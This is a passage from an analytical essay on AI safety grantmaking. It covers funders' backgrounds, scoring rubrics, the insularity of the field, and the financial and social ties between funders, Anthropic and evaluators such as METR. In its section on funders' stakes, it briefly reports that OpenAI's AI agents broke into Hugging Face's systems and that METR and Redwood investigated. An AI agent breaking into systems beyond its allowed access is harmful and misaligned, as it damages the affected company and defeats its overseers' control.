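To support this explanation, Green-Lowe checked the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of staff at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He counted someone as an advocacy expert only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including at least one job that involved persuading people to adopt a political position.

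He found one clear expert, five unclear cases and ten people with minor political experience, such as internships. He counted each unclear case as half an expert and each person with minor experience as 15% of one, which gave the equivalent of five experts. The same method gave 19 researchers, or nearly four for every advocate.

The exact ratio depends heavily on the five unclear cases. At least one was a vacancy at Longview, which a researcher or an advocate might have filled.

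| How the five unclear cases count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as each, as Green-Lowe did | 19 | 5 | 3.8 |
| All as advocates | 16.5 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| All as researchers | 21.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every version of the count, but some of Green-Lowe's other choices also raised the ratio. He counted recent graduates and people who had studied policy at Washington think tanks as researchers. When a funder did not say who handled which grants, he included all of its grant evaluators, some of whom may have worked only on technical research. He also left out SFF's anonymous recommenders.

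Green-Lowe noted that the ratio of researchers to advocates was similar among grantmakers (four to one) and in the field they fund (three to one). He thought grantmakers were funding people like themselves. The causation could also run the other way, with the makeup of the field shaping who funders hire. If three quarters of the people in AI governance are researchers, a funder that hired 24 of them at random would expect to get 18 researchers. He counted 19, so the funders' staff were about as research-minded as everyone else in the field.

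The imbalance can still do harm, because a field that recruits its funders from its own ranks tends to reproduce the mix it started with. Training has the same effect. A former CAIP colleague counted more than ten fellowships that prepared people for AI safety research and none that led directly into advocacy.

Green-Lowe also found that none of the people making AI safety grants at the five funders had ever been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. One had spent a decade as a fundraiser, and a few had worked for ordinary charities. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for ten years, but that person worked on a different cause.

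A grantmaker who had lobbied Congress could have judged CAIP's lobbying better, while one from a traditional foundation might have made the same decision but explained it more clearly.

In 2026 a reader suggested that experienced grantmakers from other fields could relieve the shortage of staff. The reply was that this sounded reasonable, but that knowledge of AI safety mattered more when a grantmaker had to work out which new organisations should exist. To get around this problem, Green-Lowe had proposed that funders hire professional grantmakers full time to examine budgets, management and targets, and pay technical experts to advise them part time. He made the suggestion to Oliver Habryka, who had described the LTFF's long struggle to recruit enough people.

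Funders also asked outsiders for advice, which the census could not measure. Green-Lowe had heard privately that many of these advisers were fairly junior, such as first-time congressional fellows who had just moved to Washington. He worried that grantmakers would trust an inexperienced friend over a veteran they did not know, and no funder seemed to record when it had overruled an expert. His evidence was a few private conversations, but SFF's recommender had deferred to people in Washington, who were apparently not enthusiastic about CAIP. A bias towards research among SFF's own evaluators therefore does not easily explain its rejection of CAIP.

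### Outlook or quality?

Green-Lowe believed his earlier posts had ruled out every good reason to prefer research over advocacy, so he concluded that the preference came from the grantmakers' personalities and relationships. This reasoning works only for readers whom the earlier posts convinced. A funder might reasonably think advocacy is riskier, because a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law, while a failed research project mostly wastes money. Grantmakers who believed this would set a higher bar for advocacy regardless of their previous jobs.

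The former colleague who counted the fellowships later asked people familiar with the funding why CAIP had failed, and several blamed its own mistakes more than any hostility to advocacy. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lost two members of its founding team early after disagreements about its direction. The colleague still thought funders set the bar too high, but gave CAIP's failings more weight than before. Since the colleague wanted more money for advocacy, this is fairly persuasive evidence that quality played some part.

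Open Philanthropy's support for another lobbying group is further evidence against a blanket refusal to fund advocacy. In August 2024, several months before its final decision on CAIP, it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan 501(c)(4). The guide *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* mentions large grants from Open Philanthropy for both ARI's political and its charitable work. Its staff could therefore find an advocacy group they liked, but supporting one group does not rule out that they may still have demanded more of advocates than of researchers.

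A funder could test the two explanations against each other by giving the same anonymised proposals, half for research and half for advocacy, to former researchers and former lobbyists. If the researchers gave the research proposals an average of 3.0 and the advocacy proposals 2.0, while the lobbyists gave them 2.4 and 2.6, the researchers would prefer research by 1.0 and the lobbyists would prefer advocacy by 0.2. Because both groups read the same proposals, the quality of the proposals could not explain the 1.2-point gap between their preferences. This result would show that background affects scores, but not which group was right.

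Open Philanthropy hired an expert in government in April 2025, shortly after it turned CAIP down. If its approval rate for advocacy proposals then rose while its rate for research stayed the same, that would support Green-Lowe's explanation. But its AI budget was growing quickly and American politics was changing, so even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to the hire.

### The argument over written scores

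Green-Lowe proposed hiring different people and using a written scoring rubric. He had spent five years helping about 30 American counties choose which homelessness services to fund. Each application earned points for specific achievements. A housing programme could get up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised, 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results.

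Green-Lowe wanted AI safety funders to publish a similar scoring rubric before taking applications. A grantmaker could still overrule the points but would have to write down why. Applicants would also benefit. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected of CAIP, he might have told them he could not do it on that budget, which would have saved about $2 million. He estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend at least $600,000 a year designing and explaining rubrics for AI governance, or roughly half a percent of its giving in that area.

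An LTFF manager rejected the idea of formal criteria outright, doubting that "a single functional fund in the world" used them. This is literally false, since several foundations publish their scoring rubrics. The manager's better argument was that the LTFF deliberately chose people with different principles, so it had no common criteria to publish. Green-Lowe answered that each manager could publish a separate set. The LTFF did score applications numerically, but Green-Lowe objected that a single overall score only records an opinion and does not correct a bias the whole panel shares.

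His claim that funders had no formal criteria was too strong. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, its judgement and the cost-effectiveness of its budget. It called its evaluation "holistic" and did not say how much weight it gave each consideration. Longview published the questions it asked and attached numerical predictions to the grants it recommended. Open Philanthropy told CAIP in general terms that its lobbying record was not strong enough, but neither funder scored CAIP on any of these points.

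Another grantmaker feared that applicants would game a rubric, and that if advocacy groups earned points for meetings with Congress, they would book hundreds of pointless ones with unimportant staffers. Economists and AI researchers call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to aim at it. Green-Lowe replied that the rubric could also score the meetings' quality, and that restaurants seldom cheat on hygiene inspections, because the easiest way to pass is to clean the kitchen.

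Hygiene is easier to assess, though, because inspectors know that dirty kitchens make people ill and can see the dirt. Nobody knows how many good meetings it takes to change an AI law, or whether the law would prevent a catastrophe. The LTFF manager who had worked at CAIP once suggested comparing projects by the "micro-dooms" they prevented. One micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would prevent 100. The manager later gave up on such estimates as too difficult and settled for best guesses. Green-Lowe thought even a rough number would be better than none.

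In the comments, a reader objected to Green-Lowe's description of AI governance as a field with almost no feedback, and said that funders could follow an advocacy campaign's progress in much more detail. Green-Lowe agreed that he had spoken too loosely and that measuring success only took more deliberate effort. He suggested counting edits to bills, favourable press coverage and the endorsements that congressional offices quote in their press releases. This concession helps his case for rubrics, which depend on observable results, and leaves less excuse for funders who never tried to measure success.

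Rubrics can still reflect a shared outlook, because somebody has to choose the weights. A team of former researchers might give 30 points for a carefully argued plan and 5 for having useful contacts on Capitol Hill, and then apply those weights fairly. Criteria can also directly favor people in the grantmakers' network. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) quotes a set of questions for judging applicants that includes how strongly people they have worked with endorse them. Applicants can score well on that more easily if the grantmaker knows their former colleagues.

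A published rubric would at least let outsiders see and dispute the weights. Green-Lowe gave the example of a disability charity whose rubric awarded five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for explaining why a project was needed. He disagreed with that weighting, but could criticise it only because the charity had written it down. Rubrics are probably more useful against favouritism towards individuals, since a grantmaker who wanted to help a friend would have to give points for something the friend had not done.

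### Money for advocacy since CAIP closed

The available figures suggest that institutional funders have changed slowly. Green-Lowe's former colleague estimated in 2025 that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. In a later tally of 158 grants that Coefficient Giving's AI fund listed for 2025, only three were for policy work. They went to the think tank RAND, another policy institute and a fellowship programme, none of which could do much lobbying.

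This tally probably understates the change. It counts a $10 million grant the same as a $10,000 one, and Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out some of its largest grants. Green-Lowe himself put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance at more than $100 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with three policy grants unless they were very large or many others are missing from the list.

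Individual donors, who can give to political groups that many foundations have to avoid, may have moved faster. A commenter on an article about direct donations to politicians in Transformer, an AI news publication, wrote that people in these communities were increasingly interested in politics and were putting money into it. But donors who know little about Washington still need advice. One person considering a gift to CAIP in 2025 thought it looked competent but could not tell whether better-informed funders had some hidden reason for refusing. To meet that need, the former colleague offered anyone giving $100,000 or more an introduction to a personal adviser. This would bring in more donors, but they would still depend on a recommendation from inside the network.

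### How closed the research field is

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the wider field from which the funders recruit as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a reading group, follow the forums, take a job at an AI company and then judge new research by what people on the same forums think of it.

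Shazeda Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the study began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund. Many of the people the team came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from physics and philosophy. They had read the same handful of books. Ahmed also said that the field had its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations.

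This method is good for showing how ideas, careers and money are connected. It is less suited to measuring how closed the field is, because people who share a funder are likely to resemble one another. Most academic fields also have a common reading list, and the study did not compare AI safety with any of them. Ahmed, who is also a critic of the field, told Overthink that many researchers found some of its work pseudoscientific.

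*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) offers more direct evidence that training affects what people find convincing. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them, mainly to learn why so few experiments in the field involve human subjects. Participants rated methods of studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of skills through reliance on AI. Some methods involved people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and others did not, such as building an automated test.

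For serious, current risks, researchers with a background in both technology and social science rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher on average than those without people. Technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points higher. For minor risks further in the future, the same estimates imply that technical researchers slightly preferred methods without people. Technical researchers also worked with other disciplines significantly less often than the social science and governance groups did.

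If grantmakers with technical backgrounds have similar preferences, they would undervalue some proposals even if they knew nothing about the applicants. But the survey was of researchers, who said practical obstacles had held them back from human research more than doubts about methods had. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and doubts about whether human research suited their work 1.3. One researcher gave up a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through one conference, and the people who agreed to interviews were probably more interested in human research than most researchers.

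Published papers show the same preference for methods that don't involve people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harm to society, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies problems such as discrimination and surveillance. This gap is partly due to the paper's definitions, which put discrimination and loss of privacy under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety.

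Much of the field also developed outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this helped it avoid some of academia's problems but may also have cut it off from some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is checking by people with no stake in the result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. The sample is very small, and new papers usually come out before anyone could have replicated their results. But if outside checks are also rare after publication, grantmakers have little to rely on except the opinions of other people in the field.

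### What co-authorship can show about funding

The largest study of the division between safety and ethics is by Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. They then mapped co-authorship, excluding anyone with only one paper in the set, which reduced the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

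Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people on the same side of the divide. If authors had chosen partners without regard to side, the figure would have been about 51%. The links across the divide depended on few people and papers. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of these links, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the same-side share rose to 90.7%.

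Roytburg and Miller's method of labelling authors makes the 83.1% hard to interpret. They placed each author on a scale from safety to ethics according to the keywords in that author's papers. Co-authors share the keywords of their joint paper, so collaborating makes their labels more alike. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have written a paper together, because its keywords would make at least one of them mixed. The collaborations across the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed records, who made up 51% of those in the network. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this does not remove the effect. The division is probably real, but the percentage exaggerates how strongly people prefer their own side.

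Even a perfect map of co-authors would reveal little about grants by itself, and the study did not include funders, applications or amounts of money. It also left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and forum posts, where much AI safety work appears. Papers are also a poor proxy for grants. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in recorded grants would predict, while governance received more money than its publications would predict.

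Co-authorship could help test whether working relationships affect grants. An analyst could list a fund's managers and advisers, then count how many steps of co-authorship separated each applicant from the nearest of them before the application. If closer applicants did better than others with equally good proposals, the connection probably mattered. The test would require data on rejected applications, as Li's study of American medical grants did, and it would work only for people who publish, so it would miss CAIP's lobbyists.

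## Financial and family ties between funders and AI companies

People in the network also have ties to the AI companies that its grantees study and sometimes criticise. The closest ties are with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, who was Holden Karnofsky's housemate at the time of the 2017 grant to OpenAI, later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with six others. One of them was his sister Daniela, who married Karnofsky and is now Anthropic's president. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was one of Anthropic's first investors.

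A funder with financial or family ties to an AI company might avoid supporting groups that could hurt the company. A group that reviews the company's safety might also hesitate to offend a funder that pays for the group's work. The ties are well documented, but there is much less evidence that they have changed any grant or finding.

### From share price to grant

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, according to Forbes India. In early 2025, he and Cari Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

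The size of the stake is not public. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that it is at most 0.8% of the company. The table shows what 0.8% would have been worth at four of Anthropic's valuations.

| Date | Anthropic's valuation | Value of 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5bn | $0.5bn |
| February 2026 | $380bn | $3.0bn |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $7.7bn |
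| November 2026, stock market listing | $1,500bn | $12.0bn |

When the shares rise, the nonprofit that holds them has more assets, and Tuna and Moskovitz can afford to give more by selling shares or spending other money sooner. Coefficient Giving's staff then have a larger budget for the grants they recommend. Stan reports that one of their grantees, Redwood Research, has a $36 million grant. In 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and the model-testing group METR after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

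Donors who gain when Anthropic does well were supporting Redwood, which investigated OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals. Their financial interest could encourage Redwood to be harsh on OpenAI as well as lenient on Anthropic. Nobody has produced evidence that it affected Redwood's findings.

By a rough calculation, a grantee has much more to lose from offending its funder than from a fall in Anthropic's share price. Forbes India estimated the couple's wealth at about $21 billion in late 2025, including an Anthropic stake of at most about $0.5 billion. If the rest has kept its value and the stake is now worth $12 billion, Anthropic makes up 37% of a $32.5 billion total. A damaging report that cut the share price by 5% would then cost the couple $600 million, or 1.8% of their wealth. If their grants shrank in proportion, Redwood would lose about $700,000 of its $36 million. Even if Anthropic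 became worthless, the grant would be about $23 million. But if the funder took offence and refused to renew the grant, Redwood would lose all of it.

Outsiders cannot yet check where the shares are. Moskovitz has said that they are "entirely in our foundation". But a spokesman for the couple declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Good Ventures' latest tax filing lists public stocks by name but groups private holdings into general categories. Now that Anthropic is a public company, a later filing should name the shares if Good Ventures owns them.

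### Staff who moved

While Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, he also advised METR without pay. METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from that time, disclosed his marriage and his financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He now works at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

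Others have made similar moves. Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff.

In government, critics worry that officials will go easy on companies they hope to work for. The same could happen in AI safety funding, since a grantmaker who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason not to fund its harshest critics. Carlsmith's move is weak evidence of this, because his job at Open Philanthropy was mainly research on how dangerous AI might be. A better test would compare the recommendations grantmakers made in their last year or two before joining an AI company with those of colleagues who stayed.

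Coefficient Giving requires its investigators to list financial interests that could create a conflict, and it bars all staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. The public summary of these rules does not mention the donors' investments, which are far larger than the staff's.

Employees of AI companies disagree about how much owning shares affects them. In one online discussion, a new Anthropic employee planned to keep the shares for now and give them up if the conflict of interest seemed worse later. Another thought the shares hardly influenced their decisions and that donating them could do a lot of good. A commenter replied that people who assess risk at these companies should ideally not own shares in them, because their judgements can affect the share price.

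### The next donors

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 could make its staff some of the field's largest donors. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press story. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' share donations with its own shares.

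Little is known so far about where Anthropic employees' donations go. Many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some were able to sell earlier. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that Anthropic bought back shares in 2025, at up to $2 million a person. The company also allowed sales of up to $6 billion in February 2026. No public list shows what the sellers did with the money. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder would give to a children's savings programme, which is unrelated to AI safety.

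Political donations are easier to trace because American law requires disclosure. Anthropic employees gave the most money in the 2026 elections to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, who led the work on AI safety laws in New York and California, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose staff also gave to both candidates, as did Redwood's. An advocacy group that Anthropic funds backed them too. The employee donations suggest that staff will support rules that bind their own employer, at least when the employer accepts them.

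In February 2026, Anthropic revised its scaling policy and recommended that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. The reviewers were to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky himself wrote that many Anthropic employees were "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) reported the remark.

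Karnofsky argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and critics called his argument motivated reasoning. A commenter under his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that so few people had mentioned his financial interest, saying that his wife was about to become a billionaire. That interest is a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but they may still be right.

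METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction. Their money may still reach METR indirectly, because METR accepts money from pooled funds, including Longview's, and an employee could give to such a fund without choosing the recipients.

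### PauseAI US

PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, its executive director, Holly Elmore, wrote that Open Philanthropy gave her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. She said she now knew the real reason: "they serve Anthropic's interests".

The conflict of interest was real in 2023, and in one way more direct than it is now. Moskovitz still owned his Anthropic shares personally, and Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy while married to Anthropic's president. But the shares were worth far less then, and Elmore's post cites no document or witness to support the motive she alleges.

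Coefficient Giving could easily have afforded to fund PauseAI US, whose budget of about $440,000 was roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient spent on AI in 2025. The funder must have thought that the campaign would achieve little or do harm, or had some other reason not to fund it. One person who replied to Elmore thought the disagreement was about ordinary questions, such as how the public would receive a pause campaign and how much useful safety work people can do inside AI companies.

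Elmore's other explanation was that effective altruists rejected a pause mostly because they would lose their reputation and access in the AI industry if they supported one. This is more plausible than a plan to protect an investment, because a grantmaker with no shares could still value good relations with the companies. Elmore also thought the opposition came from the Bay Area core of the movement, and that younger and less involved members liked the idea of a pause.

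There is some evidence that donors with a stake in Anthropic will sometimes fund its opponents. PauseAI US counts the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters, and that fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led the 2021 Anthropic investment round that Moskovitz joined. Moskovitz told The New York Times, for its story on the day of the listing, that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". Tallinn's example is stronger, because a shareholder gives up much more by funding a protest group than by making a statement. Transformer also printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving, its main funder, which suggests that at least some grantees feel free to embarrass the funder.

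### METR

In September 2026, a post by the Substack writer Kevin Bass drew nearly 5 million views. Bass (2026) argued that METR could not review Anthropic independently because it depended on money from Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, and wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". He said the same money paid for alarming journalism about AI, partly through the Tarbell Center, which funds reporters and publishes Transformer. He also argued that this alarm increased demand for reviewers like METR, and he called for Congress to investigate.

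METR does not accept money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It does not name Coefficient Giving among its funders. Its first large grant, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, a fund run by the conference organisation TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its other funders include the Pew, Packard and Sijbrandij foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute.

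Some of Moskovitz's money could still reach METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to METR. Moskovitz supplied almost half of the money in the fund's main 2026 round. He would then be one donor among many, a much weaker tie than Bass described. Bass's claim about the Tarbell Center is better supported. The center acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says that donors do not control its reporting.

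Bass also claimed that Anthropic stock made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. If Good Ventures holds the shares and its other assets have stayed at about $9.5 billion, the stake was about 45% of the total at May's valuation and 56% at the listing price, so the claim was probably a slight overstatement in September and may be true now. But it does not support Bass's argument that METR's funders would fail along with Anthropic. Most of METR's named funders have no known connection to Good Ventures, and Good Ventures was a multibillion-dollar foundation before the shares were worth much.

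The funders' replies answered only part of the accusation. Moskovitz said he would get "no personal benefit" from the shares. That addresses personal greed, but a foundation's leaders may also want it to have more money to give away. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, correctly said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving, but his staff still recommend almost all of the couple's grants. Protos, which reported these replies, did not check Bass's claims.

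METR's published work is better evidence. In October 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its own models. According to Zvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. It agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", that is, models having goals their makers did not intend. Anthropic may have got the verdict it wanted, but a reviewer trying to please the company would have had little reason to criticise its evidence so openly.

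Social ties may be a bigger concern than money in METR's case. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recognised about half of METR's staff as people who had been around the AI safety community for four to eight years. Barnes replied that only two or three had worked full-time on technical AI safety before METR hired them. The two accounts are compatible, since people can belong to a community for years without having a job in it. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. This access should make their reviews much better informed, but people who share an office tend to become friends, as they did at Constellation.

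Other research groups have looser rules than METR. On its *Support us* page, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists model evaluations for xAI and a small pilot project for Anthropic among its work for clients.

### An alleged campaign

The Stanford Review, a student publication, made the broader accusation in 2026 that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for slowing AI down. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. A week later, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. METR and Redwood published their 91-page investigation in August. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and Dario Amodei then published an essay calling for a slower pace.

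The Review documented many ties among the people involved, including marriages, former jobs, shared funders and old EA Forum accounts. It also found that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his announcement. This shows he arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. The open letter named the two nonprofits that had helped organise it, so some of the coordination was public.

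The Review's evidence does not establish its further inferences that the network planned the whole sequence and might have a hidden purpose. The sequence began with a security failure at OpenAI, which no effective altruist is known to have caused. Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", which a campaign meant to help Anthropic would be unlikely to do. The Review also did not produce any instruction from a funder to a grantee. People who share friends, donors and a belief that AI is dangerous would probably all respond to such an incident, many of them at about the same time.

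The accusations also conflict. Elmore thinks the funders suppress calls for a pause to protect Anthropic, while Bass thinks they spread alarm to enrich it. Both can be right only if the funders pay for warnings about AI but avoid anything that would seriously restrain Anthropic. In 2025, David Sacks, a White House official, had similarly accused the company of using fear to obtain favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings. Even so, sincere people can persuade themselves that what helps their company also helps the world.

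### Donors who agree without coordinating

A 2026 essay on the EA Forum argued that Anthropic employees' donations would favour work that fits the company's plans, even if the employees did not conspire and each gave sincerely to the groups that seemed most useful. The employees share friends, sources of information, philanthropic advisers and an interest in the company's success. Research that makes Anthropic's models safer to sell would therefore get more money, and groups that want the company to stop or submit to outside control would get less.

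The essay compared this to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute has become less able to report that a drug doesn't work. On this view, losing that ability is harmful even before there is anything bad to report. A commenter added that the similarity in views starts before people are hired, because those who already accept Anthropic's approach are more likely to take a job there.

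The author acknowledged that employees have varied views and that governments and other foundations were also starting to fund the field. The author made three predictions for the next five years. Money from Anthropic shares would exceed 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. Funding for groups that had called for binding limits on advanced AI would grow more slowly than average. METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found substantial money from governments or from outside the industry.

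The first prediction could come true quickly. Coefficient Giving expects to supply about 54% of the field's money in 2026. If 37% of that counts as Anthropic wealth, as estimated above, the company's shares already account for about 20% of the field's money, before employees have given anything. If the co-founders gave 1% of their pledged $112 billion to AI safety each year, they would add $1.12 billion to the $1.85 billion the field expected in 2026, and Anthropic wealth would make up about half of the total. This would show that the field depended on Anthropic's shares, but not that the dependence had changed anyone's conclusions.

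The second prediction is more relevant to bias but harder to interpret. The field's total funding is expected to more than triple from 2025 to 2026, so a campaign group whose budget tripled would still count as growing slowly. Such groups might also grow slowly because they were badly run, as some people said of the Center for AI Policy. A fairer test would compare groups of similar quality and check whether donors with Anthropic shares support the company's critics less often than other donors do.

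The third prediction may never be properly tested. METR, which refuses money from AI companies and their employees, announced $71 million in new funding commitments over about six months in 2026. If it keeps growing, the prediction's exception for outside money will apply. METR's growth would show that an evaluator can raise large sums without Anthropic's employees, but not whether taking their money would have changed its findings.

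## Dependence on funders and anonymous criticism

METR can refuse money from AI companies because other donors pay for its work. People who might report favouritism at an AI safety funder rarely have other funders to turn to. They usually learn about a questionable grant by working in the field, where many jobs depend on a few funders.

Organisations might keep quiet even about a fair-minded funder, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an organisation spends $1 million a year, and its director sees a 3% chance that a public complaint would lead its main funder to withdraw. If that funder supplies 80% of the budget, as Good Ventures often did by Todd's estimate, the expected loss is $24,000 a year. If it supplies 10%, the expected loss is $3,000. The director has eight times as much financial reason to stay silent in the first case, even though the funder is equally likely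 to withdraw in both. Any benefit from the complaint would go mostly to others, such as applicants the funder had overlooked.

Friendship also discourages criticism. A researcher who works on evaluating longtermist projects observed that they get little public evaluation, partly because the likely evaluators and the people they would judge meet at the same conferences. GiveWell had an easier start because its staff did not know the leaders of the charities they assessed. The January 2023 post *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* complained that people feared annoying an important funder even when public evidence supported their concerns.

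### "Doing EA Better"

*Doing EA Better* appeared the same month and runs to more than 20,000 words. About ten people contributed, and most of them worked on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Most had insecure jobs that depended on grants, or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They remained anonymous because they thought they could lose jobs, invitations and grants if they signed.

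They argued that effective altruists welcome "shallow" critiques but resist "deep" ones. A shallow critique suggests an adjustment within accepted methods, such as rating a programme 12% higher, and uses the movement's own vocabulary. A deep critique questions the methods, criticises prominent people or starts from different political views.

The group also objected to the term "value-aligned", which funders and employers use for people who share their aims. *Doing EA Better* argues that in practice it means agreeing with an orthodoxy that includes longtermism, utilitarianism and a standard method for choosing causes. If so, an applicant who criticises part of it may seem less committed to doing good. The group said it had seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers were not value-aligned enough, but it named no examples that readers could check.

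Others understood the term differently. A commenter on the February 2023 post *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* thought that spending an evening criticising an organisation showed that a person cared about its goals. John Halstead, a researcher who had written on climate change for the movement, argued that colleagues work better together when they agree on concrete questions, such as whether stopping AI progress would be good. That is a sensible reason for an organisation to hire people who agree with it, but a weaker reason for a funder to require agreement, because a funder can fund separate groups that disagree.

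*Doing EA Better* accepted that funders sincerely promised not to punish criticism, but doubted the promise because few deep critiques got funding, grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, and major donors were socially close to leading scholars. It concluded that it would be rational to drop any project that might look like a deep critique.

When a reader asked for one concrete example of a high-quality deep critique that had received too little consideration, another suggested an essay that *Doing EA Better* had already cited. The essay, a pseudonymous entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. It won no prize, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, later collapsed. One commenter thought the essay would have had more effect if it had said less about conflicts of interest in general and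 more about what was wrong with cryptocurrency. Another thought it was already quite concrete. The judges seem to have undervalued an important warning, but there is no evidence that they did so to please a donor.

Halstead asked a similar question and said he had been rewarded for his own attack on GiveWell, which argued that the movement had spent most of its money badly. The group, posting as ConcernedEAs, replied that he was a well-known researcher at a core organisation with largely orthodox views. It conceded that its definition of a deep critique had neglected the critic's seniority. The amendment is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any well-received critique could then be called shallow or its author too senior.

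ConcernedEAs also argued that they could point to few examples because frightened people do not publish. That is true, but a community without fear would also have few suppressed critiques, so the lack of examples supports neither side. Drafts that people abandoned, along with their reasons at the time, would be more informative.

### What happened to Cremer and Kemp

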